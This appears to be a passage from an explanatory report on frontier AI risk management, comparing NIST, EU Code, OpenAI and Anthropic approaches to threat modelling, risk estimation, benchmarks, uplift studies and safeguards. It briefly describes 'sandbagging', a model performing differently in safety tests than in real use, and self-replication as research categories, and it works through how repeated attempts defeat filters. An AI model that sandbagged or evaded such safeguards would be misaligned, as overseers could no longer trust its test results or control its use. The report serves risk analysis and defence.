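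In Practice 1.2, the developer turns its forecasts into threat profiles. Each profile identifies who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would need to complete, how relevant the model is to each task, and the resulting harm. The table shows an invented profile of a small criminal group whose members pose as people's relatives and urgently ask for money. The harm is that victims lose their savings.

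| Task | Relevance of the model |
|---|---|
| Find targets and details about their families | Moderate: the model can sort through public posts, but the group could also buy such details |
| Write the first message | High: the model writes fluently in many languages |
| Keep up the conversation | High: one criminal could manage hundreds of chats at once |
| Collect the money through other people's bank accounts | Low: the group needs accomplices |
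| Move the money out of the banks' reach | Low: the group needs contacts and time |

With such a profile, the developer can see that better writing may not lead to more theft. If the group's accomplices can collect only 50 payments a month, it can't steal from more than about 50 people in that time, however many messages the model writes. If the group is limited by how many messages it can write, the same model could multiply the amount it steals. A large fraud ring with hundreds of bank accounts would therefore need its own profile. NIST similarly points out that a criminal organisation and a state might use automated discovery of software flaws in different ways.

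NIST's guidelines cover only deliberate misuse, so every threat profile starts with a malicious actor. NIST recommends basing profiles on real data, case studies or expert opinion, and adding new ones as research reveals new misuses. It also recommends that developers document how they chose their profiles and why they think the set is broad enough. OpenAI develops similar threat models for the dangers it tracks most closely and for others it is still researching.

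### The EU Code's list and open search

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU Code of Practice, combines the two approaches. Signatories must always assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. They must also search for other systemic risks in three steps:

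1. List possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, drawing on sources such as past incidents, near misses and information about similar models.
2. Analyse the nature and sources of each risk.
3. Decide which of these are systemic risks that stem from the model.

The examples for the first step go far beyond weapons to include major accidents, damage to public mental health, loss of privacy, concentration of power and harm to non-human welfare. The sources to consider in the second step include the model's tendencies, the tools and access it has, and the setting in which people use it. In the fraud example, a model that can only chat could write the scam messages, but with an email account and a payment tool it could run much of the scam itself. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) note that many company frameworks concentrate on capabilities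 and cover access and setting less systematically.

To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. Speed and irreversibility strengthen the case but are not essential. The first requirement excludes harms that ordinary models cause just as easily, however common they are. Signatories must then write scenarios of how each risk they identify could come about.

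The result of the open search depends on the company's judgement in the third step. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the company's framework under California law and the public summary of its EU framework. It covers only the four risks that the Code specifies, so if OpenAI's open search identified a fifth, the document does not list it.

The compulsory list led OpenAI to address harmful manipulation, which it does not track under its own Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's work on this risk is still at an early stage. The company calls its approach "exploratory", sets no tiers for manipulation, and thinks monitoring after release may suit such risks better than testing before it.

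### Foreseeable misuse and severe impacts

The Berkeley Profile (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*) covers unintended harm as well as misuse. It recommends that developers identify all reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses and abuses of a model, including those outside its intended purpose, and then consider the effects on individuals, groups and society. It draws on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights for questions, such as how someone could use the model for surveillance (the right to privacy) and whether it could displace workers (the right to decent work).

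Developers should also look for factors that could make an impact severe or catastrophic. One is correlated failure. If hospitals, banks and power companies all rely on the same model, a single flaw could disrupt them all at once, even if each had good reason to consider its own use safe. Other factors are bias that affects large numbers of people, damage to democratic processes, and disruption of the labour market. Badly specified objectives are also a factor. Social media algorithms, for example, served users extremist content because their developers had trained them to maximise engagement.

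According to Barrett and colleagues, the impact is typically greater when more of these factors are present, particularly if they interact. They advise developers to prioritise risks by possible impact as well as likelihood, so that an unlikely catastrophe still gets attention. They also recommend tracking important risks that nobody can measure yet. But Version 1.1 has no scoring system for combining the factors, so a developer could end up with a long list and limited guidance on what to examine first.

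### How a risk gets onto a company's list

Under version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI makes a capability a "Tracked Category" if the resulting risk meets all five criteria in the table. The company tests for these capabilities and prepares safeguards against them. In May 2026, it still described the framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | What it can leave out |
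|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm | Dangers whose mechanism nobody has worked out |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for harm | Dangers that are hard to test for |
| Severe | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Smaller harms, and harms that deaths and dollars capture poorly, such as lost trust in elections |
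| Net new | An outcome that was not possible at that scale, at that cost or for that actor with existing tools, such as those of 2021 | Old harms that AI makes no larger, cheaper or more accessible |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that no feasible measure can remedy | Slow harms that people could still reverse |

The fake-relative scam would fail the severity test. If a million victims each lost $5,000, the total would be $5 billion, far less than the hundreds of billions required. OpenAI deals with lesser harms through other safety measures, and argues that a high bar helps the worst risks get the attention they deserve. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a much lower bar, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, but this applies to a single incident, so a million separate thefts might still not qualify.

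Three areas met all of OpenAI's criteria in 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Nuclear and radiological weapons did not, although few dangers are more severe. OpenAI explained that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that building such weapons involves considerable obstacles, such as getting fissile material. It also dropped persuasion because the risks did not fit its criteria, and argued that many of them need society-wide solutions.

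The measurability criterion makes sense for thresholds, because a threshold that nobody can test for will never trigger a safeguard. But a risk that is hard to test for can be as severe as any other, so difficulty of measurement is a poor reason to stop monitoring it. OpenAI partly resolves this with "Research Categories", which it studies without formal thresholds. They include nuclear and radiological weapons, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, and "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in safety tests than in real use. This is close to the Berkeley Profile's advice to track risks that nobody can yet measure.

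The blogger thezvi objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific, named and measurable dangers. A serious risk can still fail one of its five criteria. Meta's 2025 framework, which partly inspired these criteria, had similar ones but did not require a risk to be measurable, so Meta could list a danger before anyone had devised a test for it.

Both companies require that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, and of their criteria this is the most likely to exclude slow and diffuse harms. Suppose people gradually stop trusting the news because so much of it is fake. The damage in any single month is not severe, and someone could always propose a feasible remedy, so the risk meets neither condition, even though society may never apply the remedy. The EU Code handles this case better because it does not require harm to be fast or irreversible.

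### Marginal risk and its baseline

The "net new" criterion is a form of marginal risk, the risk that a model adds compared with a baseline. The baseline matters because people ran fake-relative scams long before chatbots, and a scammer can copy a script from the internet. A developer that blamed its model for every such scam would exaggerate the danger and might withhold a useful product without protecting anyone. NIST also points out that existing tools may serve criminals better than a foundation model does.

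The main dispute is over the baseline. In Practice 1.3, NIST recommends comparing a model with the tools threat actors already have, including existing models. This baseline moves whenever someone releases a better model. Suppose every new model enables scammers to defraud 10% more people than the one before, and developers consider a 10% increase acceptable. After five releases, the number of victims has grown by 61%, since 1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61, and every release has met the standard. If the models come from five companies, each can correctly use a rival's model as its baseline, and none has to account for the total increase.

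OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline avoids this problem, so on this issue the company's test is stricter than the government's draft. But the baseline becomes harder to apply as the years pass, because testers have to work out what a novice could have done with tools that few people still use. It is also a poor guide to how much harm withholding a particular model would prevent, which may be very little if anyone can download an equally capable model for free.

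OpenAI may relax its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions would slow a race to the bottom, but the least careful developer would still influence how far the others could lower their safeguards.

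The EU Code also has a moving baseline. Signatories don't have to meet its security commitment for a model that is less capable than some model anyone can download. A thief would presumably have little reason to steal the weaker model. But each time someone releases a stronger open model, the exemption covers more models, even if that release made the world more dangerous.

Ziosi and colleagues (2026) list as an open problem how to account for this build-up across the industry when measuring risk. Developers could reasonably measure risk against both a fixed year and current tools. The first comparison would show how much the danger has grown since that year, and the second would show how much difference one more release makes. A developer that reports only the second can't tell whether the total risk has become unacceptable.

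### Hazard identification in other industries

Engineers in older industries have structured methods for finding hazards. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to the intended behaviour of each part of a process. For an AI agent that handles refunds for a shop, the team might use "more" to consider a refund larger than the customer's payment, and "no" to consider a refund made without any check of the order. The team then looks for possible causes and consequences of each deviation.

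In fault tree analysis, engineers start from an unwanted event and work backwards to its causes. They connect causes with "and" if the event requires all of them, and with "or" if any one is enough. In the scam example, a victim loses money if the model writes a convincing message, *and* the victim believes it, *and* the bank lets the payment through. The model writes the message if it fails to recognise the scam *or* if the criminal gets round its refusal. The tree shows that a bank's payment checks could prevent the loss even when the model's safeguards fail.

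A fishbone diagram also works back from an event to its causes. In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers divide a system into parts and ask how each could fail.

All these methods are harder to apply to a foundation model. A HAZOP team needs to know what a system should do before it can look for deviations. The refund agent has a clear purpose, but the model underneath it may have thousands of uses. Developers also can't easily divide a model into parts with known functions. Criminals, unlike corroded pipes, also adapt. If one bank blocks the payment, the scammer can look for victims at another. The methods may therefore suit a particular product built on a model better than the model itself.

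There is little evidence on how well risk identification techniques work for frontier AI. In their 2025 comparison, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that researchers had barely explored the question, especially for discovering new risks. Koessler and Schuett consider fishbone diagrams useful under high uncertainty but unsuitable where causes interact in complex ways, as in a race between competing companies. They also recommend published taxonomies of AI risks to reduce blind spots, but warn that these can make a search look more complete than it is. Wisakanto and colleagues have proposed a method adapted to AI, in which analysts trace how each of a system's capabilities, knowledge and access could lead to harm. These recommendations and proposals do not yet show that the techniques would help a developer find dangers it would otherwise have missed.

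Records of past incidents can help developers identify risks, but many databases depend on voluntary reports and probably overrepresent events that attracted publicity. Incident records also can't include a type of accident that has never happened.

The companies rely more on threat modelling and on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. According to the 2025 comparison, companies often cite red-teaming as a way both to discover new risks and to test safeguards, without explaining how they use it for each. The two purposes call for different instructions, because testers who spend a week trying to get past a model's refusals on biological weapons are unlikely to discover a new kind of fraud. The EU Code requires signatories to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which gives testers more room to find dangers nobody had listed.

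## Estimating risk from test results

After identifying a risk, a developer needs to estimate how large it is, a step called risk analysis. Under ISO 31000, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, analysts examine the possible sources of harm, the events that could follow, the likelihood and severity of those events, and how well existing controls work. The standard recommends combining several techniques when events are highly uncertain, because each technique provides only partial information.

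AI companies rely mainly on model evaluations, which might show, for example, that a model can solve 30% of a set of hacking exercises. The risk also depends on the attackers and the defences they face, which this score doesn't measure. NIST notes in AI 800-1 that controls on dangerous materials may affect the real risk more than the model does.

### From a test score to an expected loss

Under Practice 1.3 of AI 800-1, the developer estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be for each threat profile. The developer makes the first estimate before training, using proxy models, and should revise it as evidence about real-world harm comes in.

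As a hypothetical example, suppose 200 ransomware groups, which lock up a victim's files and demand payment, operate in a country. Each has a 2% chance a year of a successful attack, and each success costs the victim $5 million. The expected loss is 200 × 0.02 × $5 million = $20 million a year, from an average of four successful attacks. If a new model raises the chance of success to 3%, the expected loss becomes $30 million. The marginal risk, the part the model adds, is $10 million a year.

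A hacking test can provide only part of the information needed to arrive at the 3% figure. Suppose a successful attack takes four steps. A group has a 20% chance of breaking into a network, then a 50% chance of taking control of it, a 50% chance of staying undetected and a 40% chance of disabling the backups. The chance of completing all four is 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 2%. If tests show that the model raises the chance of breaking in from 20% to 30% and does not help with the other steps, the overall chance becomes 3%.

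NIST recommends that developers also consider the number of malicious actors, their motives and capacities, the barriers they face, and how well society can defend itself. The table shows why these factors matter, using the same model in every row.

| Change to the example | Expected loss a year with the model | Marginal risk a year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $30 million | $10 million |
| Defenders also use the model, so groups succeed only 2.2% of the time | $22 million | $2 million |
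| The model attracts 100 new groups, which are as successful as the old ones | $45 million | $25 million |
| Groups attack richer companies, which lose $8 million each time | $48 million | $28 million |
| The model attracts new groups, and all groups attack richer companies | $72 million | $52 million |

An expected loss also does not show how losses are distributed. Four attacks a year at $5 million each have the same expected loss as a 0.2% annual chance of a $10 billion disaster. An insurer could absorb the four attacks every year, but the disaster might bankrupt it. A developer that cares most about catastrophes should therefore report the chance of very large losses separately.

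A developer that uses a capability threshold would draw a different conclusion from the same test. Suppose its threshold is a 50% chance of breaking in. The model reaches 30%, so the developer needs no further safeguards. It would reach the same conclusion if the country had 2,000 ransomware groups, although the marginal risk would then be $100 million a year. If the model reached 55%, the developer would have to add safeguards even if only two groups existed and the marginal risk was $350,000.

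### Cheap tests before costly ones

In Practice 4.1, NIST recommends testing a model during training, after training, and again once it is part of a product. Developers can begin with automated or other inexpensive tests to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If the results are inconclusive or suggest a danger, developers should move to more expensive and precise tests.

This order works when the cheap test is easier than the real task. A model that cannot answer basic questions about network security is unlikely to guide someone through an attack, so the developer can stop testing after a low score. A high score is much weaker evidence of danger, because a model may know the answers and still fail on a real network. NIST warns that cheap tests sometimes suggest dangers that more realistic tests do not confirm. These false alarms waste the developer's time and money, but missing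 a real danger could do much more harm to other people.

A low score is reassuring only if the test measured the model's full capability. NIST therefore recommends elicitation, which means maximising the model's performance by methods such as changing the prompts, training the model further on the task, or adding scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and check its own work). Refusals can also distort a score, because a model may refuse questions it is able to answer.

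Real attackers may have more time, money or skill than the testers, and NIST recommends that developers account for any such gap when interpreting the results. In the ransomware example, suppose the testers worked for a week and reached a 30% chance of breaking in, but the developer thinks criminals with a year could reach 40%. Using the higher figure raises the overall chance of success to 4% and doubles the marginal risk to $20 million. However, the extra ten percentage points are a judgement about tests that nobody has run.

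Some gaps are difficult to close however much a developer spends. Testers cannot try out a real weapon on people, and knowledge about biological and chemical weapons is often closely guarded. Testers can give volunteers a harmless task of similar difficulty, but then someone has to judge how similar it is. NIST recommends consulting experts when designing tests, but acknowledges that a developer may not have access to the right ones.

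The test questions may also have appeared in the model's training data, so a high score could reflect memory rather than ability. Developers should avoid such overlap and measure any that remains.

Finally, NIST recommends comparing test results with what happened after similar models were released. If an earlier model also reached 30% and ransomware attacks did not increase, the developer has a reason to lower its risk estimate. If nobody knows what happened, NIST suggests further tests in realistic settings. The developer should document how its test tasks relate to capabilities and risks, including the uncertainties. This documentation would let an outsider see how the developer got from a score to a risk estimate.

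### What a benchmark score can support

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that evaluators use to compare models. NIST's AI 800-2, a draft from January 2026, sets out practices for automated benchmarks, mainly for the technical staff who run them. It divides the work into three stages:

1. Define what the evaluation is for and choose benchmarks that suit it.
2. Set up and run the evaluation.
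3. Analyse and report the results.

The first stage can change the answer a great deal. If a developer wants to know whether its model helps criminals break into company networks, a benchmark of general programming questions would precisely measure a different ability. NIST says that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective of an evaluation but are useful when time, expertise or money is short. They are best suited to the cheap first tests in Practice 4.1.

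Government AI institutes from several countries have produced similar best-practice guidance on automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). The guidance covers writing and debugging the evaluation code and running experiments to draw out a model's full capabilities.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026) distinguishes two things that a test score can measure. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the test. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the much larger set of similar questions that the test could have included.

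Generalised accuracy is usually more relevant to risk than accuracy on the benchmark itself, because criminals will not limit themselves to the benchmark's questions. It is also less certain. Suppose a model gets 70% of 200 questions right. If those questions are a random sample of a larger set, the standard error is √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 200) ≈ 3.2 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for generalised accuracy is about 64% to 76%. A developer with a threshold of 75% could not be confident that the model was below it.

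*New Report*, NIST's announcement of the report, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. Evaluators should therefore state which one they are estimating and what they assume about the questions. Asking each question several times can make the estimate of generalised accuracy more precise. Evaluators can also use a generalised linear mixed model, a statistical method that estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. This method often gives narrower intervals, but it requires further assumptions, which evaluators then need to check.

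Keller and colleagues tried the method on results from 22 language models. The models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks, one about simple tables and one about whether arguments were logically valid. When a table question was repeated, their answers tended to be consistent, and most of the variation was between questions. Their answers to repeated logic questions were less consistent.

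Two models with the same average score could pose very different risks of misuse. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving any hacking task on each attempt, while another always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. Both score 50% on average. If a criminal can try each task five times and recognise when an attack has worked, the first model will succeed on about 97% of tasks (1 − 0.5⁵) and the second on 50%. A developer that publishes only the average score would hide this difference.

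The analysis also found that the question writers' difficulty labels for science questions were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Some of the labels may be wrong. But if different tasks are hard for people and models, a developer cannot safely assume that a model will fail at a task because experts consider it hard.

### Measuring how much a model helps people

Even a perfect benchmark would measure only what the model can do alone. To find out how much the model helps a person, researchers need an uplift study, in which some people do a task with the model and others do it without. NIST's November 2026 draft, SP 2400-801, is about this kind of measurement.

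The precision of the estimate depends heavily on the number of people or attempts. Suppose the figures in the ransomware example came from a study in which testers playing criminals broke in on 8 of 40 attempts without the model (20%) and on 12 of another 40 with it (30%). The difference is ten percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −9 to +29 points. Each point adds $1 million to the expected yearly loss in this example, so the study is compatible with anything from a $9 million reduction to a $29 million increase.

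A company could truthfully report that this study found no statistically significant uplift. A reader might take that to mean the model is harmless, although the best estimate of the risk is still $10 million a year. Narrowing the interval to about three percentage points either way would take roughly 1,600 attempts in each group, which would be very expensive for a study of laboratory work.

Some recent experiments outside misuse show that a well-designed study can measure how much more one model helps people than another. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of working time to make a model-training program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

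Random assignment makes it less likely that the faster group was simply more skilled. But the study compared two models, so the 1.8 figure does not measure how much Fable 5 helps someone who would otherwise have no AI, which is the moving baseline problem again. The study was also only a pilot on a single legitimate task.

The first trial in an earlier METR series, with data from February to June 2025, found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower. A second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools and a larger group. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) reports that more and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The people who benefited most were probably the least willing to join, so the study likely underestimated the benefit.

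The researchers had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered, and they could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. They concluded that the results were too unreliable to show how AI tools currently affect productivity, and decided to redesign the experiment.

Misuse studies could have similar problems. The volunteers are presumably law-abiding people who can spend only a few days on the study, while a real attacker may be more determined or more experienced. A developer should adjust the result for this difference, as it would for any other gap in its tests. As people use AI for more tasks, it also becomes harder to find a control group that knows how to work without it.

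### How companies use early warnings and comparable models

The companies' frameworks use tests in a similar order to Practice 4.1. In the 2025 versions that Ziosi and colleagues examined, Anthropic made an initial assessment of the relevant capabilities, then a fuller one where necessary. Microsoft used leading indicators, which are early signs of a dangerous capability, to trigger a deeper assessment. General risk management standards rarely include such triggers, and Guide 51, which describes risk analysis in detail, does not mention them. Adding them is a real contribution by the companies, since it lets them reserve scarce expertise for the models that need it.

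Industry practice generally involves three kinds of assessment, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by an industry body of frontier developers. For ransomware, they could work as follows:

- In a relative capability assessment, the developer compares the new model's scores with those of a model it has already judged safe enough to release. If the new model is consistently weaker at hacking and related tasks, the developer may stop there.
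- In a bottleneck assessment, it tests for the capability that experts think is holding attackers back, such as breaking into the network. If the model can't provide it, the attack should remain difficult even if everyone has the model.
- In a threat simulation assessment, people try to complete a large part of the attack on a practice network, some with the model and some without. The developer then compares their success rates.

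Each kind of assessment requires fewer assumptions than the one before it, but more resources. A relative assessment depends on the earlier safety decision, so if the company was wrong about the old model, it will probably be wrong about the new one. It also depends on tests that can still distinguish between models. The Forum recommends replacing benchmarks that no longer do this, and using the same prompting methods for both models.

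A comparison can also miss a new kind of ability. A model that can operate a computer may be more dangerous than its predecessor even if it scores lower on written questions. The Forum recommends that experts consider whether such an ability removes an obstacle for attackers. The medical device standard, ISO 14971, is stricter and requires a manufacturer that relies on the risk analysis of a similar device to systematically evaluate how the differences could affect the hazards. Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether AI companies do this. Meta used comparable models to decide which tests to run. Anthropic asked whether a model was "notably more capable" than earlier ones, but a model can be only slightly more capable overall and much better at one dangerous task.

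A bottleneck assessment relies on the experts having found the right bottleneck. Suppose the model in the ransomware example also raises a group's chance of staying undetected from 50% to 75%, but the developer tests only how much the model helps the group break in. The developer would then estimate a marginal risk of $10 million when the true figure is $25 million. A threat simulation that included both steps would be more likely to reveal the underestimate.

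In the same example, the risk estimate depends on how the company combines its results. Each of the two improvements alone raises the overall chance of success from 2% to 3%. Together they raise it to 4.5%, because the chances of success at each step multiply (0.30 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.40). A company that added the two increases would get only 4%, and one that looked at each result separately might decide that neither was large enough to matter.

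Ziosi and colleagues found that the frameworks often did not explain how a company combines results from different methods, how much weight each gets, or what a given score implies about the likelihood and severity of harm. Several companies mentioned threat modelling but rarely published their threat models. Companies may do more of this work internally than their frameworks describe.

OpenAI reached a typical conclusion in August 2026, when it said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. That is a sensible reason to take precautions while testing continues, but readers cannot tell from it whether the chance of serious harm was 1% or 50%.

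The EU Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires signatories to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm from each systemic risk. They should base the estimate on model tests, information from outside the company, and risk models showing how the harm could occur. Their elicitation effort should match what people who want to misuse the model could manage. But they can express the estimate as a number, a range or a word such as "moderate", so a company could comply without giving a figure to compare with later events.

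### Estimates and false precision

The ransomware calculation resembles the procedure by Campos and colleagues, whose worked example also uses fictional figures. According to the Frontier Model Forum, threat simulations can quantify risk because they measure success across much of an attack instead of on a single skill.

A common objection to such numbers is that they look more exact than they are. The product of three guesses is still a guess, but "$10 million a year" sounds like a verified figure. Managers may remember the figure and forget the assumptions. They may also give too much attention to losses that are easy to count, such as ransom payments, and too little to harms that are harder to count, such as a hospital having to turn patients away.

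Analysts can partly answer this objection by giving ranges. Suppose experts in the ransomware example think there are 100 to 400 groups, that the model raises each group's chance of success by 0.2 to 3 percentage points, and that a successful attack costs $2 million to $10 million. The marginal risk is then $400,000 to $120 million a year. The extremes are unlikely, since all three inputs would have to be at their lowest or highest together. A computer can draw values for each input thousands of times, and analysts can then report how often each result comes up.

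Even a range that wide can settle a decision. A developer prepared to accept a risk of $200 million a year could release the model, while one prepared to accept only $100,000 could not. A developer with a limit of $20 million would need a narrower estimate. The number of groups varies by a factor of 4 and the cost of an attack by a factor of 5, but the effect of the model varies by a factor of 15, so a better uplift study would probably help more than a better count of criminal groups.

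The objection is stronger for events that have never happened. Police and insurers have records of ransomware attacks, so an analyst can start from a known rate. For an AI-assisted pandemic, experts could disagree about the starting probability by a factor of a thousand, and a range that wide may not help with any realistic decision. A clear description of the scenario and its main uncertainties may then be more useful than a number. In Practice 1.3, NIST advises considering both quantitative and qualitative assessments, where possible, and acknowledging uncertainty when communicating the results.

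Developers could start by checking their estimates for common crimes. NIST suggests documenting how past predictions compare with the actual impact of similar models, when that information is available. This will take years. If a developer predicts six successful ransomware attacks a year and the true rate is still four, there is about a 21% chance of seeing six or more in a single year. Over five years, the chance of seeing at least 30 attacks when the true average is 20 falls to about 2%, but by then criminals will be using newer models. Combining records from several countries could provide the same evidence sooner, if the countries count attacks in the same way.

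## Choosing safeguards and deciding on release

If a model poses more risk than its developer is willing to accept, the developer has to reduce the risk or hold the model back. Standards call this step risk treatment, while companies usually speak of mitigations or safeguards.

### The options for treating a risk

ISO 31000 lists seven options for dealing with a risk. An organisation can avoid the risk by not starting or continuing the activity, take on more risk to pursue an opportunity, remove the source of the risk, make harm less likely, limit the consequences, share the risk (for example through insurance), or knowingly retain it. The Berkeley Profile keeps the NIST framework's shorter list, in which developers can mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept a risk.

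Company safeguards mostly make harm less likely. All twelve policies in *Common Elements* included measures against misuse of a released model, such as access restrictions, and all but Naver's included protection against theft.

Removing the source of a risk would mean the model never has the dangerous ability. NIST suggests leaving certain material, such as biological sequences, out of the training data, or using "unlearning" methods to reduce what a model knows about harmful subjects. But a model that knows little about viruses is also less useful to vaccine researchers.

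Limiting the consequences usually takes help from outside the company. For the most advanced chemical and biological threats, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to an attack and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to them early.

Guide 51 says product designers should first make the product itself safe, then add guards, and only then warn users about the remaining dangers. A filter that screens a chatbot's answers is a guard, because the dangerous ability is still in the model. By this standard, AI companies rely heavily on the second-best option, partly because the same knowledge often has both good and bad uses.

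### Matching safeguards to expected abilities

Under Objective 2 of AI 800-1, the developer decides which safeguards each expected ability would require, and makes sure it will have the time and money to build them. Suppose a company expects to have a model in nine months that is good at finding software flaws, but needs a year to build a reliable filter for requests to find them. If it works this out before training, it can start on the filter sooner or postpone the release, rather than discover the problem a week before the launch, when it will be under pressure to release the model with a weaker filter.

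NIST recommends that developers compare the costs and benefits of safeguards, give evidence that the planned ones are adequate, and write down what they will do if later tests show otherwise. They can also revise their safeguards when their tolerance for risk changes, for instance because they expect greater benefits from the model. This is reasonable in principle, but a company that wants to sell a model can easily find new benefits to justify such a change.

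Anthropic's earlier policies listed the controls required at each AI Safety Level. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. It uses the levels only to describe existing protections. For future abilities, it describes the safety argument a developer should be able to make, because Anthropic found lists of controls "overly rigid".

An argument can cover safeguards that nobody had invented when the company wrote its policy. But outsiders can more easily check whether a company has installed a given control than whether its argument is "strong". Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should ultimately judge the arguments.

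### Protecting the model from theft

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, so most other safeguards depend on keeping the weights secure.

Under Objective 3, developers first estimate the risk that their model will be stolen. NIST recommends considering who might want the model, how skilled they are, and whether an employee might help them. Where relevant, developers can have security experts attempt a break-in. Developers should then choose protections in proportion to the risk, such as limiting which employees can access the weights, requiring two people to approve access, and guarding against large data transfers.

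NIST also advises developers not to build a model whose safety depends on secrecy until they have sufficiently reduced the risk of theft. If they learn that this risk has increased, they should adjust or halt development until it is under control. The advice applies before release because a thief can take a model as soon as it exists. OpenAI's framework similarly requires security controls during development for models that reach its "High" threshold.

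Anthropic has taken a narrower view of insiders, and in May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders and those working for a state from the attackers that its third level of security must withstand. Anthropic reasoned that the relevant biological and chemical threats involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that people were more likely to gain such access through a general method of bypassing the safeguards than through theft. But a single insider who published the weights would also give large numbers of people that access, so the argument depends on such a leak being unlikely.

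Anthropic also promises less security than it recommends. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, it thinks developers would probably need security roughly equal to SL4, the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. For its own models of this kind, it commits to keeping protections at least as strong as those of its third safety level and extending them to more uses.

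Under the EU Code, signatories must set a security goal that specifies which attackers they intend to withstand. The goal must cover both insiders and outside groups. Signatories' security measures must meet this goal, but they can phase the measures in as the model becomes more capable.

### Testing safeguards before relying on them

NIST warns that safeguards are often brittle and that there are few ways to test them under real-world conditions. Developers should therefore have evidence that a safeguard works before they count on it. Much of this evidence comes from red-teaming (Practice 4.2).

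A red team's failure is reassuring only if the team was at least as likely to succeed as a real attacker. NIST recommends choosing testers for their expertise and independence, giving them a clear goal and a reward for reaching it, and telling them at least as much about the model as an attacker would know. If real attackers have more time or money, the developer can compensate by giving the testers extra access or splitting the task into easier parts. If the testers attempt a harmless substitute for the real task, it should be no harder than the real one, or they might fail where an attacker would succeed.

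A filter is also more likely to fail against someone who keeps trying. Suppose it stops 99.9% of attempts to get dangerous help, and each attempt has the same independent chance of getting through. A red team that makes 100 attempts has about a 10% chance of getting past the filter at least once, while a criminal who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance. A developer could reduce that chance by closing accounts after repeated suspicious requests, provided the criminal can't open new ones.

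Developers can also combine several safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic described a plan with four layers: controls on who gets access, filters that work during a conversation, slower and more detailed monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to newly discovered weaknesses. If each layer missed one attack in ten and their failures were unrelated, one attack in 10,000 would get past all four. But the failures are probably related, because a request disguised well enough to get past one filter may also get past the next. Developers therefore need to test the whole system as well as its parts.

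In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding weaknesses in its chemical and biological filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. It compared an automated red-teaming system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September. The comparison is demanding because hundreds of people took part in the programme, but Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself. Outperforming bounty hunters also does not show that the system would match a state's full-time team.

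### Judging the risk again after treatment

As in the swimming pool example, Guide 51 has the designer judge the risk before and after adding a safeguard. If the residual risk is still too high, the designer adds another and judges again until the risk is tolerable.

In the earlier ransomware example, a new model added $10 million a year to the expected losses from 200 criminal groups, or $50,000 per group. Suppose the developer will accept at most $3 million of this added risk. It builds filters that it expects to stop 160 groups from getting useful help, which would leave a residual risk of 40 × $50,000 = $2 million. Its red team then finds that the filters would stop only 100 groups, so the residual risk is $5 million and the developer needs another safeguard. It starts checking customers' identities, which stops all but 40 groups from opening an account. If half of those get past the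 filters, the residual risk falls to 20 × $50,000 = $1 million.

ISO 14971 also requires manufacturers to check whether a safeguard creates new hazards. For example, the identity checks might keep out security staff at a small hospital who would have used the model to find and repair flaws. If a medical device's residual risk is still too high and further reduction is not practicable, the manufacturer can weigh that risk against the medical benefits. Patients who bear a device's risk usually also receive its benefit, whereas a hospital hit by ransomware may never have used the model that helped the attackers.

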